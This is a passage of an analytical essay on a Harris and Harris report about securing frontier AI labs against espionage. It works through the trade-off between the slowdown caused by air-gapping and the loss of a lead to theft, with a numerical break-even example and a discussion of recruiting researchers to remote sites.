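Harris and Harris accept that security slows research, but argue that a fast lab has no real lead if its rivals can steal its work. They believe Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American labs. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, but most are anonymous and the published text has many redactions, so outsiders can't check how strong the evidence is.

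They think falling behind China because of excessive security would be just as bad as falling behind because of theft. They therefore want private companies, perhaps with government subsidies, to build "convenience tooling" that makes highly secure AI development less disruptive. They wrote in April 2025 that workable prototypes could be ready within 12 months, but offered the details only in private briefings. They also want the government to extend its lists of approved software to the libraries that frontier labs use, and to give reviewers enough resources to keep up. Both proposals would lower *k* in the formula.

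Their argument depends on the size of the slowdown. Suppose a lab is nine months ahead of a rival that works at the same speed, and would lose the whole lead to theft if it stayed connected. It isolates itself for two years, and the air gap stops all theft. If its cycle takes 1.10 times as long, the lab loses about two months of progress and is still nearly seven months ahead. If its cycle takes 1.95 times as long, it loses almost twelve months and ends up nearly three months behind. The lab stays ahead only if its cycle takes less than 1.6 times as long, which means keeping *k* below 13 when *f* is 5 percent.

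But the air gap probably wouldn't stop all theft. Researchers told Harris and Harris that some ideas could each make training ten times as efficient, and that one expert could explain one to another in ten minutes. If enough ideas still leaked through conversation to halve the nine-month lead, the break-even point would fall from 1.6 to about 1.23.

A lab could also lose researchers if it isolates itself, which the formula leaves out. Harris and Harris recommend building new research sites far from cities, where eavesdropping is harder, and admit that some people used to living in San Francisco might not come. They suspect that many of the best researchers would accept the conditions because they see the work as a calling. Researchers who can choose between several well-paying labs may be less willing, especially if the other labs are still connected.
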